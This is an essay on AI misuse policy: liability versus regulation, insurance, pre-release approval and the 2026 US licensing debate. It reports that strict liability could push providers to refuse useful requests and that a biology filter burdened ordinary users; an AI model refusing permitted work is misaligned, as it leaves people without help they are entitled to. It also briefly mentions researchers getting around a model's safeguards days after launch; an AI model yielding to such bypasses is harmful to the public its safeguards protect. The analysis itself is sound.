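Filters, staged release and identity checks restrict many people who would never have caused harm. Prosecutions and damages claims fall mainly on people who did cause it, but they begin only after the user has the output.

Enforcement after the fact is meant to undo harm or deter it, but it is bad at undoing harm caused by delivered information. A court can make an attacker pay a hospital for cancelled appointments, but it cannot take the exploit out of circulation or bring back a patient who died.

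The threat of punishment can deter people from using a dangerous output even after it has been delivered and can't be recalled. People act partly on the penalties they expect, so the threat of a trial next year can stop someone from using an exploit today.

In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the economist Steven Shavell argues that deterrence has to be a large part of the case for liability, because ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply. Legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system.

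The threat of punishment deters better when people expect to get caught. Someone who hopes to gain $100,000 from an attack and sees a 1% chance of conviction will go ahead unless conviction would be at least as bad as losing $10 million. If the chance is 20%, a penalty as bad as losing $500,000 is enough. A provider's logs can support deterrence by helping police identify attackers. But no realistic penalty will deter someone who is willing to die or whose government protects them.

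### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares making injurers pay for harm with setting safety rules in advance. Shavell identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer will be sued, and how much each system costs to run. For AI outputs, these factors apply differently to the user and the provider.

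Users know their own plans far better than a regulator does, so there is a case for leaving them free to act and holding them responsible for the results. A provider usually knows more than a regulator about the weaknesses of its own filters. But a government may have secret intelligence about attackers that no provider has seen. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that regulation can then correct for companies that underestimate the danger.

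Few users could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe. Large providers could pay for much more, but the damage from a sufficiently bad epidemic would exceed any company's assets.

A user may be hard to sue because they are anonymous, in another country or hidden behind a stolen API key. A provider is easy to find, but the victim has to show that the provider's model contributed to the harm. A company that discovers malware on its servers usually cannot tell whether a model helped write it, or which one. The best evidence may be in the provider's logs, so liability could give providers a reason to keep fewer of them. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring providers to keep logs for a minimum period.

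Even with the logs, a provider can argue that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere. Courts generally hold a party liable only for losses it caused, and this defence gets stronger as free open-weight models improve. Liability is also harder to settle across borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

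Courts spend money only on cases where someone alleges harm, while a regulator has to check harmless people too. This favours prosecuting a few users over investigating a million. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a government could review all of those models fairly cheaply, but if a review delayed a release, everyone waiting for the model would have to go without it for longer.

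Shavell concluded that societies are fairly sensible in using liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. AI misuse can cause both kinds of harm. A fraud with one victim resembles an ordinary legal dispute. An epidemic is more like a pollution disaster, because it harms many people, is hard to trace and costs far more than the person responsible could pay.

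### A $1 billion harm and a $10 million company

In a hypothetical case, a small security company asks a model for an exploit to test its clients' systems. A leak would cause $1 billion of harm, and safer storage would cut the chance of one this year from 1% to 0.1%. The company has $10 million, and courts would hold it liable for a leak half the time.

The safer storage reduces the expected harm by 0.9% of $1 billion, so it is worth $9 million to society. In Shavell's model, though, the company considers only what it expects to pay:

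$$p \times q \times \min(h, y)$$

Here *p* is the chance of the harm, *q* is the chance that a court holds the company liable, *h* is the size of the harm and *y* is the company's assets. Since the company can't pay more than $10 million, the storage is worth only 0.009 × 0.5 × $10 million = $45,000 to it. If the storage costs $100,000, the company saves money by going without it, although society would gain $9 million from it.

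When injurers often escape liability, courts can raise the damages for those found liable, for example by doubling them if half escape. But doubling a $1 billion award does little to deter a company that has only $10 million. Prison can deter people who have little money to lose, and Peter Williams's 87-month sentence may deter other exploit sellers, but prison is better suited to deliberate crimes than to careless storage of dangerous outputs.

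Shavell also suggests placing liability on someone who has some control over the injurer. For example, the AI provider could inspect a customer's security before letting its model write exploits for them. If these inspections reduced the risk by the same amount, they would be worth $4.5 million to a provider that had at least $1 billion and was liable half the time. With double damages and $2 billion in assets, they would be worth the full $9 million.

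Insurance could also change the company's decision. If the law required it to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $5 million a year with ordinary storage and $500,000 with safer storage, so improving its storage would save it $4.5 million a year in premiums. The company probably wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it expects to pay only $50,000 a year without it.

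This works only if the insurer can check the storage. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the company no longer even risks its own $10 million. Economists call this weakening of incentives *moral hazard*.

| Arrangement | Value of the precaution to whoever must take it |
|---|---|
| Company liable, without insurance | $45,000 |
| Company liable for double damages, without insurance | $45,000 |
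| Company fully insured, insurer checks storage | $4.5 million |
| Company fully insured, insurer cannot check | $0 |
| Provider liable | $4.5 million |
| Provider liable for double damages | $9 million |

Under *strict liability*, the provider would pay for any harm its model caused, however careful it had been. Because it would collect only a small part of the benefit that customers get from its answers, it might refuse many useful requests to avoid a rare lawsuit.

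Under a *negligence* rule, a provider pays damages only if it took too little care. This puts less pressure on it to refuse legitimate customers, but judges have to decide how good its filters should have been. They may also overlook precautions that are hard to assess, such as research into better safeguards.

### Who would insure a catastrophe?

Insurers already cover many small AI accidents, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The most commercial coverage any one company can buy appears to be about $20 billion. The damage from the exploit in the example would be below that limit, but a $100 billion harm would leave at least $80 billion uninsured.

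Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion claim but many AI start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. These estimates use financial data from mid-2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, so they are out of date for the fastest-growing companies.

Requiring providers to hold more money for accidents would not necessarily make them more careful. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for this purpose. They are racing for a market they think is enormously valuable, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. If Trout is right, the formula overstates how much liability would change a provider's behaviour, but Trout is relying on intuition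 rather than measurement.

Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes from a specialist insurer, ideally one they own together. The insurer could fund safety research that benefits them all, charge riskier developers more and refuse to cover the riskiest. The law would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

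An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly for insurers as regulators. Courts learn only what the parties to a lawsuit tell them, and government agencies can inspect only a small sample of an industry's conduct, while insurers already set and monitor safety standards. But Trout also records that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. A catastrophe that has never happened would be especially hard to price.

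A compensation fund could help victims even when nobody can identify the attacker. Tran points to existing schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, which can pay people without a long dispute over fault. But if every AI provider paid the same fee, none would save money by being more careful. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology that may not offer a comparable public benefit.

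### Approval before release

Enforcement after release works best when the early harms are small enough to learn from. If a model helps with petty fraud, the provider can use the first cases to find what to fix, and courts can compensate the victims. The first case might be the worst if one answer could help start an epidemic, and such irreversible harm is the main reason to require government approval before a company releases a model.

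Approval also has to prevent enough harm to justify the delay. Suppose a one-month review would cost the developer and the public $100 million in lost benefits, the model has a 1% chance of enabling a $20 billion harm, and reviewers would catch the problem half the time. The review would prevent $100 million of expected harm, which equals its cost. If the harm were $200 million instead, the review would prevent only $1 million of expected harm.

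Reviewers may well miss the problem. Claude Fable 5 underwent extensive outside testing, but Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards within days of its launch. Tran argues more generally that some harms emerge only when people use an AI system in the real world, so advance assessments cannot reliably predict them.

A regulator must also write the rules before it knows which models will be dangerous. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many existing thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly among the most advanced. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem with proposals to pause AI that improves itself, since it is unclear whether a ban would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training system. Lorica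 generally prefers applying existing laws to particular uses of AI.

A single rule can burden lawful users. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell high-risk parties from low-risk ones has to set one standard for everybody. The best standard matches the average risk, so safe parties take too much care and dangerous ones take too little. Fable 5's first biology filter burdened ordinary users in the same way.

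Relying on lawsuits can discourage useful work too. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009), Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that courts make mistakes, so even a careful company cannot predict whether it will lose a case. Some companies respond by not innovating. Clear safety standards can reassure them if meeting the standards removes or reduces their liability.

Ball proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises. Developers that met a high standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Several bodies could compete, so one badly designed standard would not bind the whole industry. But full protection would remove a developer's financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Reducing the damages instead would preserve some of that incentive.

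#### The US debate in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security noted that the administration could not lawfully require licences without authority from Congress. Ten days after the executive order, the government's export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it could not release them broadly until the administration approved in July.

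*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls this functionally equivalent to licensing. It warns that a president could give one political party early access or delay a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also fears that officials could use approval to force concessions from AI companies and restrict speech.

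Companies also cannot comply with rules they have never seen. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. OpenAI complied with the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

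Many of these critics object to how the government used its power more than to the power itself. Transformer agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the June system arbitrary. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council recommends that the government publish criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any emergency order. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

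Some proposals combine advance controls with liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a draft Senate bill that would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

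Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for lighter rules and notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who says he wants a light touch. His stated preference is hard to reconcile with the June orders.

### Where each kind of control does better

Punishment and liability work better than advance approval when whoever causes the harm has enough to lose, investigators can trace the harm, and no single incident is catastrophic. Much fraud and defamation meets these conditions, as does careless handling of outputs by a company that can pay for the damage. In these cases, requiring advance approval would burden many lawful users to prevent harms that courts can deter and partly repair.

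Controls before delivery work better than liability and punishment afterward when one output could cause enormous harm and the user cannot pay damages, is hard to find or does not fear punishment. But these controls achieve little if the user can get the same help from a free model.

Large providers fall between these cases because they can pay for many harms but not the worst ones. Shavell's model supports combining minimum safety standards with liability for such companies. The government can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the prospect of paying damages leads the riskier companies to exceed it. If companies are too poor or too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and the standard has to be as strict as it would be on its own. Minimum safeguards and liability could therefore both help prevent a $1 billion exploit, but preventing an epidemic that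 would bankrupt every company involved would depend almost entirely on the safeguards.
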